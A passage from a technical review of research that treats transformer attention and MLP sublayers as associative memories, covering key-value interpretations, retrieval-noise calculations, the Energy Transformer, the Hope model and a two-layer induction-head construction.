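| text8, large models | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

The character-level results are the fairer comparison because both networks used a method that lets each head learn how far back to look. The Transformer-XL in the last row did not, so persistent vectors may not explain all of the 3.4-point gain. The design also doesn't inherently use fewer parameters, since a layer with as many persistent vectors per head as an MLP has units is the same size as an ordinary block.

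In further tests on text8, removing the persistent vectors left a transformer without MLPs, which did poorly even though its attention matrices still had 38 million parameters. Using separate softmaxes for context and persistent vectors did worse than using a joint one. Giving each layer a single set of full-length persistent vectors, instead of dividing them among heads, did worse than using separate softmaxes. Reserving half the heads for each kind of memory did not work well either, though that version also had fewer usable parameters. A transformer that kept separate MLP sublayers but replaced ReLU with softmax also did worse than the all-attention network.

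Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed that fixed key-value pairs can replace MLPs at this scale without clearly hurting performance. Geva and colleagues accept this result but object that it reveals little about the MLPs in ordinary transformers, because a network can work without a component even if that component does something quite different from its replacement in the networks that have it.

### What a trained model's keys and values contain

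Geva and colleagues examined the MLPs of an existing model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. The model was trained on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Each MLP had 4,096 units, so the model had 65,536 keys in all. The researchers conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the words likely to come next.

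"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tests its claim about keys on 10 units chosen at random from each layer. It computes each unit's match score on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and the whole sentence.) Graduate students in language processing read the 25 highest-scoring prefixes for each unit and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

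The annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One unit in layer 1, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning, and one unit in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. A separate test on 1,600 units supported this difference between lower and upper layers. Removing the last word of a prefix changed the match score more than removing the first, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

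For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output embedding matrix, as if it were the final residual-stream vector, and ranked the vocabulary by the result. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the token that followed the prefix that activated the unit most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 per cent. Random guessing would match 0.0004 per cent of the time, so the link between keys and values is real, but the tokens still differed for more than 96 per cent of units. The low rate in the early layers may partly reflect the method, which assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way.

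The link was clearer for values that strongly favoured one token. Of the 100 values that did so most strongly, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 of the 100 predicted the right next token for at least one of their unit's top 50 prefixes. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and that word followed 92 per cent of its unit's top 50 prefixes, including "owing in large".

Geva and colleagues also studied how the units combine, using 4,000 prefixes from held-out data. A typical prefix activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's units, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction did not match any single unit's top prediction. When at least one unit agreed with the layer, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 per cent of cases. Most predictions therefore combine the outputs of multiple units, though very common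 patterns may have units of their own.

The same happened between layers. The residual stream's top prediction usually stayed the same after the MLP's output was added, even when the MLP's own top prediction was a different token. When the residual stream's prediction did change, it rarely changed to the MLP's and usually became a third token, a compromise between the two. Geva and colleagues suggest that the MLP may sometimes act as a veto, lowering the top token's score so that another token overtakes it.

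This work is often cited for the claim that MLPs store facts, but its evidence does not support a claim that strong. A unit that responds to "substitutes" or to television has learned a pattern in the training text, not a fact about the world. The annotations also describe only the extreme cases, because the students read only the 25 prefixes that activated each unit most strongly. If at least a tenth of the units are active on a typical prefix, then the average unit is active on at least a tenth of prefixes, or about ten million in the training data.

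*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* gives a different key-value account, in which every past training input is a key. It is based on the exact result for linear layers described earlier. Geva and colleagues' keys are the 4,096 rows that remain after training, each shaped by many inputs. The accounts are compatible, but a "memory" is a training example in the first and a unit in the second.

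### Single units as memories

Later researchers mostly accept the key-value formula but dispute that a single unit should be called a memory. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why single units might be meaningful. In the residual stream, no individual coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the model's output unchanged. An MLP's hidden layer can't be freely rotated in this way, because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. This encourages features (the properties of the input that a model represents) to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

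Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Their preferred explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that involves many units. The directions are not quite orthogonal, so the features interfere, but the interference is small if few are present at once. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, which fits this explanation, though some of those patterns were related, such as text ending in "press" and text about the press.

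Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, make the stronger objection that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons. If so, a feature's key and value are both spread over the layer, and a list of what each unit responds to would miss most of what the layer represents. Methods that edit facts by changing particular MLP weights have a related problem. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, found that such edits also distort a model's representations of other entities.

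One response has been to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the MLP's own keys and values are nearly as easy to interpret, which would weaken the case for training an extra network. But this claim is relative, and it leaves open whether a unit's most obvious pattern accounts for most of what the unit does.

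Both sides can be partly right. Some units have a clear main pattern, such as the one that predicts "part", while others can be understood only in combination with others. The formula is the same for both kinds, so we can't use it to work out how many there are of each.

### How noisy is each kind of retrieval?

Superposition implies that an MLP tolerates interference between the things it stores. Zhong and colleagues connect this to the activation function by calculating how much noise different match scores let through. They start from an outer-product memory, a matrix that stores $N$ pairs as a sum:

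$$S = \sum_{i=1}^N v_i k_i^\top, \qquad S k_i = (k_i^\top k_i)\,v_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(k_j^\top k_i)\,v_j$$

Reading the matrix with the key $k_i$ returns the right value, scaled by $k_i^\top k_i$, plus crosstalk from every other pair. The inverse signal-to-noise ratio is the expected squared length of the crosstalk divided by the squared length of the signal, so 0 means perfect retrieval and 1 means as much noise as signal. To cover attention and MLPs as well, Zhong and colleagues replace the inner product with a general match score $\kappa$, called a kernel:

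$$\mathrm{SNR}^{-1} \approx N\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(k_j,k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i,k_i)^2}$$

The formula assumes that all keys and values are independent random vectors with standard Gaussian entries. If each key has $d$ entries, its inner product with itself is close to $d$, and its inner product with another key has mean zero and mean square about $d$. For a linear memory, where $\kappa$ is the inner product itself, the ratio is $Nd/d^2 = N/d$. ReLU halves the ratio because it sets negative crosstalk to zero and leaves the signal unchanged. For the exponential kernel $\exp(k_j^\top k_i/\tau)$ with temperature $\tau$, the mean square of the crosstalk from each pair is $e^{2d/\tau^2}$ and the squared signal is $e^{2d/\tau}$.

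The table gives results for 64-dimensional keys, 1,000 stored pairs and $\tau = 8$, the divisor a standard attention head would use ($\sqrt{64}$).

| Kernel | Inverse signal-to-noise ratio | $d=64$, $\tau=8$, $N=1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| linear | $N/d$ | 15.6 |
| ReLU | $N/(2d)$ | 7.8 |
| exponential | $N/\exp\!\big(2(\tau-1)d/\tau^2\big)$ | 0.0008 |

The noise has nearly eight times the power of the signal with the ReLU kernel, but less than a thousandth of the signal's power with the exponential kernel. To keep the noise at a given level as $N$ grows, the dimension of a linear memory has to grow in proportion to $N$, while the dimension of an exponential memory with $\tau = \sqrt d$ has to grow only as $(\log N)^2$. Softmax also divides by the sum of the exponentials, but this leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged.

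One experiment supports the contrast between the linear and exponential kernels, though only for attention. Zhong and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, with either linear or softmax attention and with different numbers of heads. With fewer heads, each head has longer keys. Linear attention did best with a single head, as expected if short keys limit what it can retrieve, whereas softmax attention did worse with only one.

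An MLP of the usual width stores $N = 4d$ pairs, so its inverse ratio is $4d/(2d) = 2$ whatever its size. If its keys were random and it were meant to return one value at a time, it would return twice as much noise as signal. Since trained MLPs are useful, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Both probably are, because training arranges the keys and most outputs combine hundreds of values, as Geva and colleagues found. What this calculation counts as noise may therefore be part of the intended output.

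The analysis also leaves out biases, which matter a great deal for ReLU. If every unit in the example has a bias of $-16$, the matching key's score falls from 64 to 48, but most of the crosstalk disappears, because the other inner products typically lie between $-8$ and $8$. Under the same Gaussian assumption, the inverse ratio drops from 7.8 to about 0.16, and with a bias of $-24$ to about 0.008. A ReLU memory can therefore be precise if it has biases, which the version that Zhong and colleagues analyse lacks.

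The exponential figure is also approximate. It assumes every key has a squared length of 64, but random keys vary in length. The result is about 0.01 for a key one standard deviation shorter and about 0.00007 for a key one standard deviation longer. This doesn't change the ranking in the table. The assumptions that the query equals a stored key and that the keys are independent matter more in practice, and real text does not guarantee that independence.

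### Precise recall and dense packing

Zhong and colleagues propose a reason why MLPs don't use the exponential kernel, even though it is much more precise. Attention often has to find one particular token, as an induction head does, so it benefits from precision. The MLP has to fit what the model has learned from its entire training corpus into a fixed number of weights. In their view, a less precise kernel makes unrelated facts more likely to share keys, so the layer holds more in total but recall is noisier.

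Their evidence is the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues designed to make MLP units easier to interpret. It multiplies each unit's input by its softmax weight among all the units in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Large inputs suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$. An input concentrated in one unit, such as $(4,0,0,0)$, passes through almost unchanged, while $(1,1,1,1)$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. The function therefore penalises features that are spread over many units. In blinded tests, the share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 to 60 per cent, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

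Zhong and colleagues treat SoLU as a mixture of the linear and exponential kernels, $\kappa(x,y) = x^\top y\,\exp(x^\top y/\tau)$. For the example above, their derivation gives an inverse ratio of about 0.00007, lower than for either kernel alone. (A rounded formula in their main text drops a factor of $e^2$ and gives about 0.000009.) This calculation again sets $\tau = \sqrt d$, but SoLU has no such divisor, and its sharpness depends on the learned size of the keys.

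They then point out that SoLU made units more specialised but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Their hypothesis predicts this pattern, but Elhage and colleagues summarise their own results as showing about the same test loss and language benchmark scores with and without SoLU. A drop on one benchmark is compatible with that summary, but by itself it is weak evidence of a general trade-off between precision and knowledge.

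An earlier result in the SoLU work fits the hypothesis better. Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU removed the loss. Elhage and colleagues had added this step to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later suspected that it also brings back superposition, because it enlarges the small, spread-out activations that SoLU has just shrunk. If so, performance fell because the models could not pack features together, and recovered once they could again. But the recovery could also come from easier training, and overall performance does not measure how many facts a model stores.

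The all-attention network is evidence against the hypothesis that loose packing requires a ReLU-like kernel. If the hypothesis were true, the network should have done clearly worse than transformers with ReLU MLPs, because all its fixed pairs use a normalised exponential kernel. On the character-level datasets, it instead matched them or came within 0.01 bits, and both large versions did so with little more than half the parameters. The models were small and the tests measured prediction rather than knowledge, so a disadvantage in storing facts could have gone unnoticed. Still, this experiment compares kernels for fixed memories more directly than the SoLU results do.

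Zhong and colleagues present the trade-off only as a hypothesis. The noise formulas follow from their assumptions and help explain why softmax attention can pick out one token among many. The claim about MLPs has much less support, because none of their experiments changes the MLP's activation function. A proper test would train models that differ only in activation function on a known set of facts, then count how many facts each could recall.

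## Architectures designed as one memory system

Calling an ordinary attention or MLP sublayer a memory is an interpretation that may be wrong. Some researchers have instead built networks in which both sublayers are memories by design. The Energy Transformer derives both from one energy function, and a model called Hope treats both as memories that learn at different speeds.

### Two memories with one energy

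*Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the transformer's stack of blocks with a single block applied repeatedly to the same tokens. Its main illustration is image completion, in which the network cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a token and receives the contents of only about half. Each pass through the block changes the token vectors slightly, until the missing patches have plausible contents.

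Let $x_t$ be a token's vector and $g_t$ the same vector after layer normalisation. A head computes queries $q_t = W_Q g_t$ and keys $k_t = W_K g_t$, and the block has two energies:

$$E_{\text{att}} = -\frac1\beta\sum_t \log\sum_{s\ne t}\exp(\beta\,k_s^\top q_t), \qquad E_{\text{mem}} = -\sum_t\sum_\mu G(\xi_\mu^\top g_t)$$

The attention energy is low when each token's query matches the keys of some other tokens. It has the log-sum-exp form that Ramsauer and colleagues used, with one term per token in each head. Their stored patterns stay fixed while the state changes, but here the keys change too, because they come from the tokens that the block is updating.

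The memory energy replaces the MLP. Its stored patterns $\xi_\mu$ are trained vectors, and the energy is low when each token resembles some of them. The derivative of $G$ is the activation function $r$, so for ReLU $G(z) = \tfrac12\max(z,0)^2$. In an image, the attention energy measures how well the patches fit together, and the memory energy measures how much each patch looks like a real one. The design therefore has a context memory in $E_{\text{att}}$ and a weight memory in $E_{\text{mem}}$.

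The block updates each token by $x_t \leftarrow x_t - \alpha\, u_t$, where $u_t = \partial E/\partial g_t$ and $E$ is the sum of the two energies. If $\alpha$ is small, $g_t$ changes by about $-\alpha M_t u_t$, where $M_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer normalisation. The energy then changes by

$$\Delta E \approx -\alpha\sum_t u_t^\top M_t u_t \le 0$$

The inequality holds because layer normalisation removes a vector's mean and fixes its length, so $M_t$ is essentially a projection multiplied by a positive number. The energy cannot fall indefinitely because normalised vectors have bounded length.

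This proves descent only for infinitely small steps. Ramsauer and colleagues' update never raises its energy at a step size of one, but the Energy Transformer has no such guarantee. Hoover and colleagues found that a step size of one, which ordinary transformers implicitly use, made the descent noticeably less smooth. For images, they took 12 steps of size 0.1.

### What the energy requires

Written out for one head, the update adds three sums to a token:

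$$-u_t = \sum_{s\ne t} a_{ts}\,W_Q^\top k_s + \sum_{s\ne t} a_{st}\,W_K^\top q_s + \sum_\mu r(\xi_\mu^\top g_t)\,\xi_\mu$$

The sum with weights $a_{ts}$ is ordinary attention, except that the head computes its values from the keys. The sum with weights $a_{st}$ has no counterpart in a transformer, because it changes a token based on the other tokens that attend to it. The sum over $\mu$ is an MLP in which each unit's key and value are the same vector.

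A two-token example shows why the block needs the unfamiliar sum. The example omits normalisation and the stored patterns. Both tokens are $(1,0)$, $W_Q$ is the identity, and $W_K = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$, so the attention energy starts at zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, ordinary attention alone moves both tokens to $(1,-0.05)$ and raises the energy to 0.05. Adding the unfamiliar sum moves both to $(1, 0.05)$ instead, and the energy falls to $-0.05$. Ordinary attention improves the match between each token's query and the existing keys, but it doesn't account for the change in the token's own key, which may worsen the match for tokens attending to it.

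A standard transformer breaks nearly every rule that the energy imposes.

| Energy Transformer | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| the same weights at every step | separate weights in each layer |
| values computed from the keys through $W_Q$ | separate value and output matrices |
| attention changes the attended token too | attention changes only the attending token |
| the MLP's output matrix is the transpose of its input matrix | two independent matrices |
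| both sublayers read the same vector, in parallel | the MLP usually reads the result of attention |
| small steps | steps of size one |

Some transformers share weights between layers, but Hoover and colleagues see no reason to expect even those to settle at a fixed point.

The MLP matrices are tied because an update is the gradient of some energy only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. For an MLP, that matrix is $\sum_i \sigma'(w_i^\top x)\,v_i w_i^\top$, which is generally symmetric for all inputs only if each value $v_i$ is a multiple of its key $w_i$. In one step, an ordinary MLP can detect one vector and write a completely different one, but the Energy Transformer's memory can only add more of the patterns that the token already resembles. It could still link France to Paris, but only by storing a pattern that contains both and filling in the missing half.

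### What the Energy Transformer can do

Hoover and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the early steps, attention supplied almost all of the useful signal to the masked patches. In the later steps, attention contributed only a blur and the stored patterns sharpened the result. The mean squared error was 0.306 for the full network, 0.403 without the stored patterns and 0.825 without attention. Letting tokens also attend to themselves lowered the error without stored patterns to 0.343. By this measure, attention contributed most of the accuracy, though mean squared error penalizes blurry images only lightly.

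The constraints halve the number of parameters in a block, from 7.08 to 3.54 million. They also seem to reduce quality somewhat. An ordinary vision transformer with 5.52 million parameters reconstructed images slightly better than an Energy Transformer with 4.28 million, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.11 against 21.51. The ordinary model was larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

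Most of the quantitative tests use graphs. The network had the highest macro-F1 score (an average that weights the rare anomalies and the normal cases equally) in six of eight tests of detecting anomalous reviews, users and accounts, and it beat a graph transformer in all eight. It also had the highest accuracy on seven of eight datasets of molecules and proteins, but the researchers tuned it on the same cross-validation scores they report, which may inflate its results. On another benchmark it came first on two of five datasets and last on CIFAR10, where it scored 63.9 per cent against 74.8 for the best model.

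These graph results are weak evidence that descending an energy helps. Six of the eight anomaly tests used a single update. The listed settings for the molecule and protein tests describe four blocks with separate weights, each applied once, and the network added random noise to its updates. The weight memory mattered little for anomaly detection too. Removing it usually lowered scores by about one point or less, whereas removing attention lowered them by about five points on average.

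Hoover and colleagues left language for future work. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) writes the energy for next-token prediction and proposes hardware for it. In that hardware, the token's neurons exchange signals with a softmax memory for attention and a ReLU memory whose weights stay fixed after training. *Operator Learning for Reconstructing Flow Fields from Sparse Measurements* (2025) uses Hoover and colleagues' block to reconstruct fluid flows, with attention for large-scale structure and the stored patterns for local structure.

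### Update frequency

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) unify the sublayers in another way. They define an associative memory as a mapping from keys to values that minimises some measure of error, and rank memories by update frequency, the number of updates per data point. In a trained transformer, they assign attention an infinite frequency and the MLP a frequency of zero.

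The infinity needs some explanation, because attention has no stored mapping to update. Suppose that, for a given query $q$, a memory must choose the single vector $m$ that best fits all the values in the context, with more weight on those whose keys match the query:

$$\min_m \sum_i s(k_i,q)\,\|v_i - m\|^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \frac{\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,v_i}{\sum_j s(k_j,q)}$$

With $s(k,q) = \exp(k^\top q/\sqrt{d_k})$, the solution is softmax attention. Attention therefore exactly solves a small regression problem for each query.

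The scale separates context memory from weight memory more accurately than it separates attention from MLPs, because an attention head's trained matrices also have a frequency of zero.

Linear attention, which omits the softmax, falls between the extremes. It keeps an outer-product memory and adds one pair to it for each token:

$$\mathcal M_t = \mathcal M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

Behrouz and colleagues compare linear attention with an MLP simplified to one matrix. Both multiply their input by a matrix learned in training, if linear attention starts from a learned $\mathcal M_0$ instead of zero. If the updates stopped, linear attention would become the simplified MLP, so these two sublayers differ only in how often their matrices are updated. Softmax attention is further from an MLP because it stores every key and value instead of a fixed-size matrix that could be frozen.

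The framework also covers training, where each step stores an association between an input and its error, as the exact result for linear layers showed. Behrouz and colleagues add that these errors depend on the current weights, so the memory helps to generate the values it will store, unlike in linear attention. They also count the optimiser as a memory. Many optimisers use momentum, a running sum of past gradients in which older ones fade. With the common decay factor of 0.9, this memory is short, since the latest seven gradients carry just over half the total weight and the latest 44 carry 99 per cent.

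Behrouz and colleagues count any change that an input causes in a network as memory, and almost any trainable component can be described as minimising some error. With such a broad definition, it is not surprising that everything turns out to be an associative memory. The more testable part of their proposal is that a model should work better if it also has memories with frequencies between zero and infinity.

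### Hope

Hope is the model that they built to test this. It replaces each MLP with a chain of MLPs, which they call a continuum memory system:

$$y_t = \mathrm{MLP}_k(\cdots\mathrm{MLP}_2(\mathrm{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Each MLP in the chain takes a gradient step after a fixed number of tokens, even at inference. An MLP with short intervals adapts quickly to the current text but soon overwrites what it has learned. MLPs with longer intervals retain information for longer, so they may still store what a faster one has overwritten. The ordinary transformer is the special case with one MLP that never updates.

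Hope also replaces softmax attention with a self-modifying version of an earlier design called Titans. This version is a set of small networks that learn to map keys to values while the model processes its input. These networks also adjust how the model computes its keys, values and learning rates. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps softmax attention and changes only the MLPs.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion. The table gives perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) and average accuracy on eight tests of word prediction, common-sense reasoning and question answering. Transformer++ is an updated version of the standard transformer.

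| Model | Perplexity, 760M | Accuracy, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B | Accuracy, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

The chain of MLPs accounts for only a small part of Hope's lead over Transformer++. Averaged over two text datasets, the larger Hope has a perplexity of 12.24 with the chain and 13.04 without it, while Transformer++ has 17.83. Removing any one of five other components, all in the part that replaces attention, increased perplexity more than removing the chain did.

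Hope was also worse than a transformer at finding information in its context. The transformer scored higher on all six recall tests, narrowly on some but by 67.3 to 41.9 on the FDA test. This would be expected if Hope has to compress the text into a limited number of weights while softmax attention keeps every token.

Hope-Attention gives a cleaner comparison because it differs from a transformer only in its MLPs. In tests that required finding facts hidden in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, it scored 100 per cent on the simplest task, while the transformer scored between 76 and 89. On the other five tasks, their scores were always within 3.3 points of each other, and each was sometimes ahead.

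The best evidence for intermediate update frequencies comes from pretrained Llama 3 models. Behrouz and colleagues used the existing MLP weights as starting points for MLPs that update at different speeds, then trained the models on 15 billion more tokens. The baseline was an ordinary Llama 3 with the same extra training. The models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. The baseline lost most of the ability it had shown when learning each language separately, while Hope with three additional memory levels almost matched the baseline's separate-language performance. In related tests, adding levels improved results, but updating the slowest level more often made them worse.

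All these results come from Behrouz and colleagues themselves, and the models they trained from scratch are small by current standards. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) argues that Hope's way of retaining knowledge is not enough for robust continual learning. The paper says this method strengthens only what the model repeatedly retrieves, and that it bases updates only on the current context, so it doesn't account for how new knowledge relates to what the model already knows.

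### Evidence about ordinary transformers?

The Energy Transformer unifies retrieval. Its weights stay fixed while the token vectors move towards lower values of an energy that its sublayers share. Nested Learning instead unifies learning, with memories that change to reduce their errors, but its components do not share a single objective. The two accounts are compatible, and in Nested Learning's terms the Energy Transformer's stored patterns would have an update frequency of zero.

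The success of such models is arguably evidence about standard transformers. The Energy Transformer performed nearly as well as a vision transformer of similar size despite its restrictions, which suggests that a pair of associative memories can provide most of what image completion needs. The Llama 3 experiment goes further by using an ordinary model's MLP weights as the starting state of a memory that keeps learning. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats the standard sublayers as single gradient steps on an energy and reports improved text models based on this view.

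The case against is stronger. Geva and colleagues objected to the all-attention network, which replaced MLPs with persistent key-value vectors, because a replacement can work well without doing what the original did. The same objection applies here. The Energy Transformer's update is a gradient because its designers tied the matrices, and ordinary training does not force a transformer's matrices into that form. Hope's language results mostly reflect a substitute for attention, so they provide little evidence about softmax attention. The Llama 3 models needed billions of tokens of further training, which may have given their MLPs a new role.

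These models show that a network built from associative memories can do much of what a transformer does, but they don't show that a transformer works the same way. Evidence that it does has to come from the weights of ordinary transformers, for example from checking whether the keys and values of trained MLP units point in similar directions, as a shared energy would require.

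## Attention and MLP matrices as stores of token pairs

Bietti and colleagues interpret each trained matrix in a transformer, whether in attention or an MLP, as a store of associations between pairs of embeddings. They tested this interpretation on small transformers, using a task that requires both information stored in the weights and information in the context.

### Reading a matrix as a list of pairs

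The outer-product memory in the noise calculations above had one term for each stored pair. Bietti and colleagues also give each pair a weight:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

Here the $u_i$ are input vectors, the $v_j$ are output vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association between input $i$ and output $j$. Multiplying $W$ by one vector of each kind gives a score for that pair, $v_j^\top W u_i$. If the inputs are orthonormal (each has length 1 and an inner product of 0 with the others), and the outputs are too, this score equals $\alpha_{ij}$.

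*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to Kohonen's 1972 correlation matrix memory. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) illustrates it with an input that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With such an input, storing a pair writes the output vector into one column of the matrix, and multiplying the matrix by the input reads that column back.

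Suppose a memory has to link three countries to their capitals. The inputs are France $(1,0,0)$, Japan $(0,1,0)$ and Peru $(0,0,1)$, and the outputs are Paris $(0,1,0)$, Tokyo $(0,0,1)$ and Lima $(1,0,0)$. With a weight of 1 for each correct pair and 0 for the rest, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by Japan's vector gives $(0,0,1)$, so Tokyo scores 1 and the other capitals score 0.

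Now let Japan's vector be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. It still has length 1, but its inner product with France's vector is 0.6. Adding up the same three pairs gives a matrix with these scores:

| Input | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Peru | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores of 0.6 are crosstalk. Argmax decoding, which chooses the output with the highest score, still finds every capital. But if France–Paris had a weight of 2, Paris would score 1.2 for Japan and Tokyo only 1, so the memory would return the wrong city.

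Setting the weights to about 1.56 for France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo, and about $-0.94$ for France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris, removes the crosstalk and makes every score exactly 1 or 0 again. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) credits this least-squares solution to Kohonen as a way to handle keys that are not orthogonal. However, the weights no longer equal the scores, so a single weight is no longer enough to tell what the memory returns.

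### Random vectors and remapping

A $d$-dimensional space can hold at most $d$ orthonormal vectors, but it can hold many more that are nearly orthonormal. Bietti and colleagues get such vectors by drawing every entry at random from a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$. Each vector then has a length close to 1. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, each about $1/d$ in size. These terms mostly cancel, so the inner product typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.09 for $d = 128$.

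This matters because their main model uses 65 input embeddings, 65 output embeddings and 256 position vectors in only 128 dimensions. When a matrix stores 65 pairs, each pair other than the one being looked up adds a product of two overlaps to a score, and this product is about $1/128$ in size. The signs are random, so these terms sum to only about $\sqrt{65}/128 \approx 0.06$, using Barnfield and colleagues' estimate of $\sqrt n/d$ for $n$ pairs in $d$ dimensions. The score of a wrong output has two more error terms of about 0.09 each, one from the overlap between its vector and the right output's, and one from the overlap between its key and the query. The typical combined error is about 0.14, compared with a score of about 1 for the right output.

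Trained embeddings may work less well because related tokens often have similar vectors. If every two inputs had an overlap of 0.6, as France and Japan do above, each wrong output would get a score of 0.6 from its own stored pair alone.

Random matrices can also be useful without training, provided that other matrices learn to respond to their outputs. Multiplying an embedding $x$ by a matrix $R$ of random Gaussian entries with variance $1/d$ gives a vector $Rx$ of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to $x$ and to all the other embeddings. Bietti and colleagues call this a remapping. It allows one residual stream to contain the same character in two roles. The vector for "a" can mean that the current character is a, while its remapped version means that the previous character was a, and later matrices can respond to each separately.

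### A task for both kinds of memory

A bigram model predicts each character from the one before it. Bietti and colleagues estimated bigram probabilities from tiny Shakespeare, a text dataset with 65 distinct characters, and used them to generate strings of 256 characters. For each string, they also picked a random successor for each of the trigger characters mentioned earlier, and used it in place of the bigram probabilities whenever that trigger appeared. In one string, for instance, every a might be followed by b and every t by s.

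For ordinary characters, the best prediction is the bigram distribution, which is the same for every string and so belongs in weight memory. The successor of a trigger is only in context memory, so the model cannot determine it the first time the trigger appears, but an induction head can retrieve it at later occurrences. The triggers are either fixed throughout training or drawn at random for each string.

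### Four matrices

To make the role of each matrix clear, the researchers simplified a two-layer transformer. It has one attention head per layer and no layer normalisation, and a single matrix $W_F$ after the second attention layer replaces the MLPs. They froze the input embeddings, output embeddings and position vectors at random values. They also froze the first layer's value and output matrices and the second layer's value matrix at random values, so these matrices only remap their inputs. They set both query matrices to the identity, so each $W_K$ acts as the whole key-query matrix. Training changes only the two key-query matrices, the second layer's output matrix and $W_F$.

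Let $e_a$ be the input embedding of character $a$, $o_a$ its output embedding and $p_t$ the vector for position $t$. The random matrices $R_1 = W_O^1W_V^1$ and $R_2 = W_V^2$ do the remapping in the first and second layers. $Q$ is the set of possible triggers, and $\pi(b\,|\,a)$ is the bigram probability that $b$ follows $a$. Bietti and colleagues show that the following matrices solve the task:

$$W_K^1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^2 = \sum_{a\in Q} e_a\,(R_1 e_a)^\top$$

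$$W_O^2 = \sum_{a} o_a\,(R_2 e_a)^\top, \qquad W_F = \sum_{a,b} \log \pi(b\,|\,a)\; o_b\, e_a^\top$$

| Matrix | Stored pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $W_K^1$ | each position and the one before it | each position attends to the previous one |
| $W_K^2$ | each trigger and its remapped copy | a trigger attends to positions that followed the same trigger |
| $W_O^2$ | each remapped character and its output embedding | the head predicts the character it attends to |
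| $W_F$ | each character and all its possible successors | the layer predicts by bigram probability |

Three of the four lists are in attention, and none of them contains the successor of a trigger, which comes from the string itself.

$W_F$ is a single linear matrix, unlike the MLP of an ordinary transformer. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) rewrites it as a ReLU MLP with one hidden unit per character. The unit for $a$ has key $e_a$, and its value is the sum of the output embeddings of all characters $b$, each multiplied by $\log\pi(b\,|\,a)$. In this form, the bigram store exactly matches the key-value description of Geva and colleagues.

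### One prediction, step by step

Suppose that a is a fixed trigger and that the string so far is "cabda". The model has to predict b. (The steps below ignore crosstalk.)

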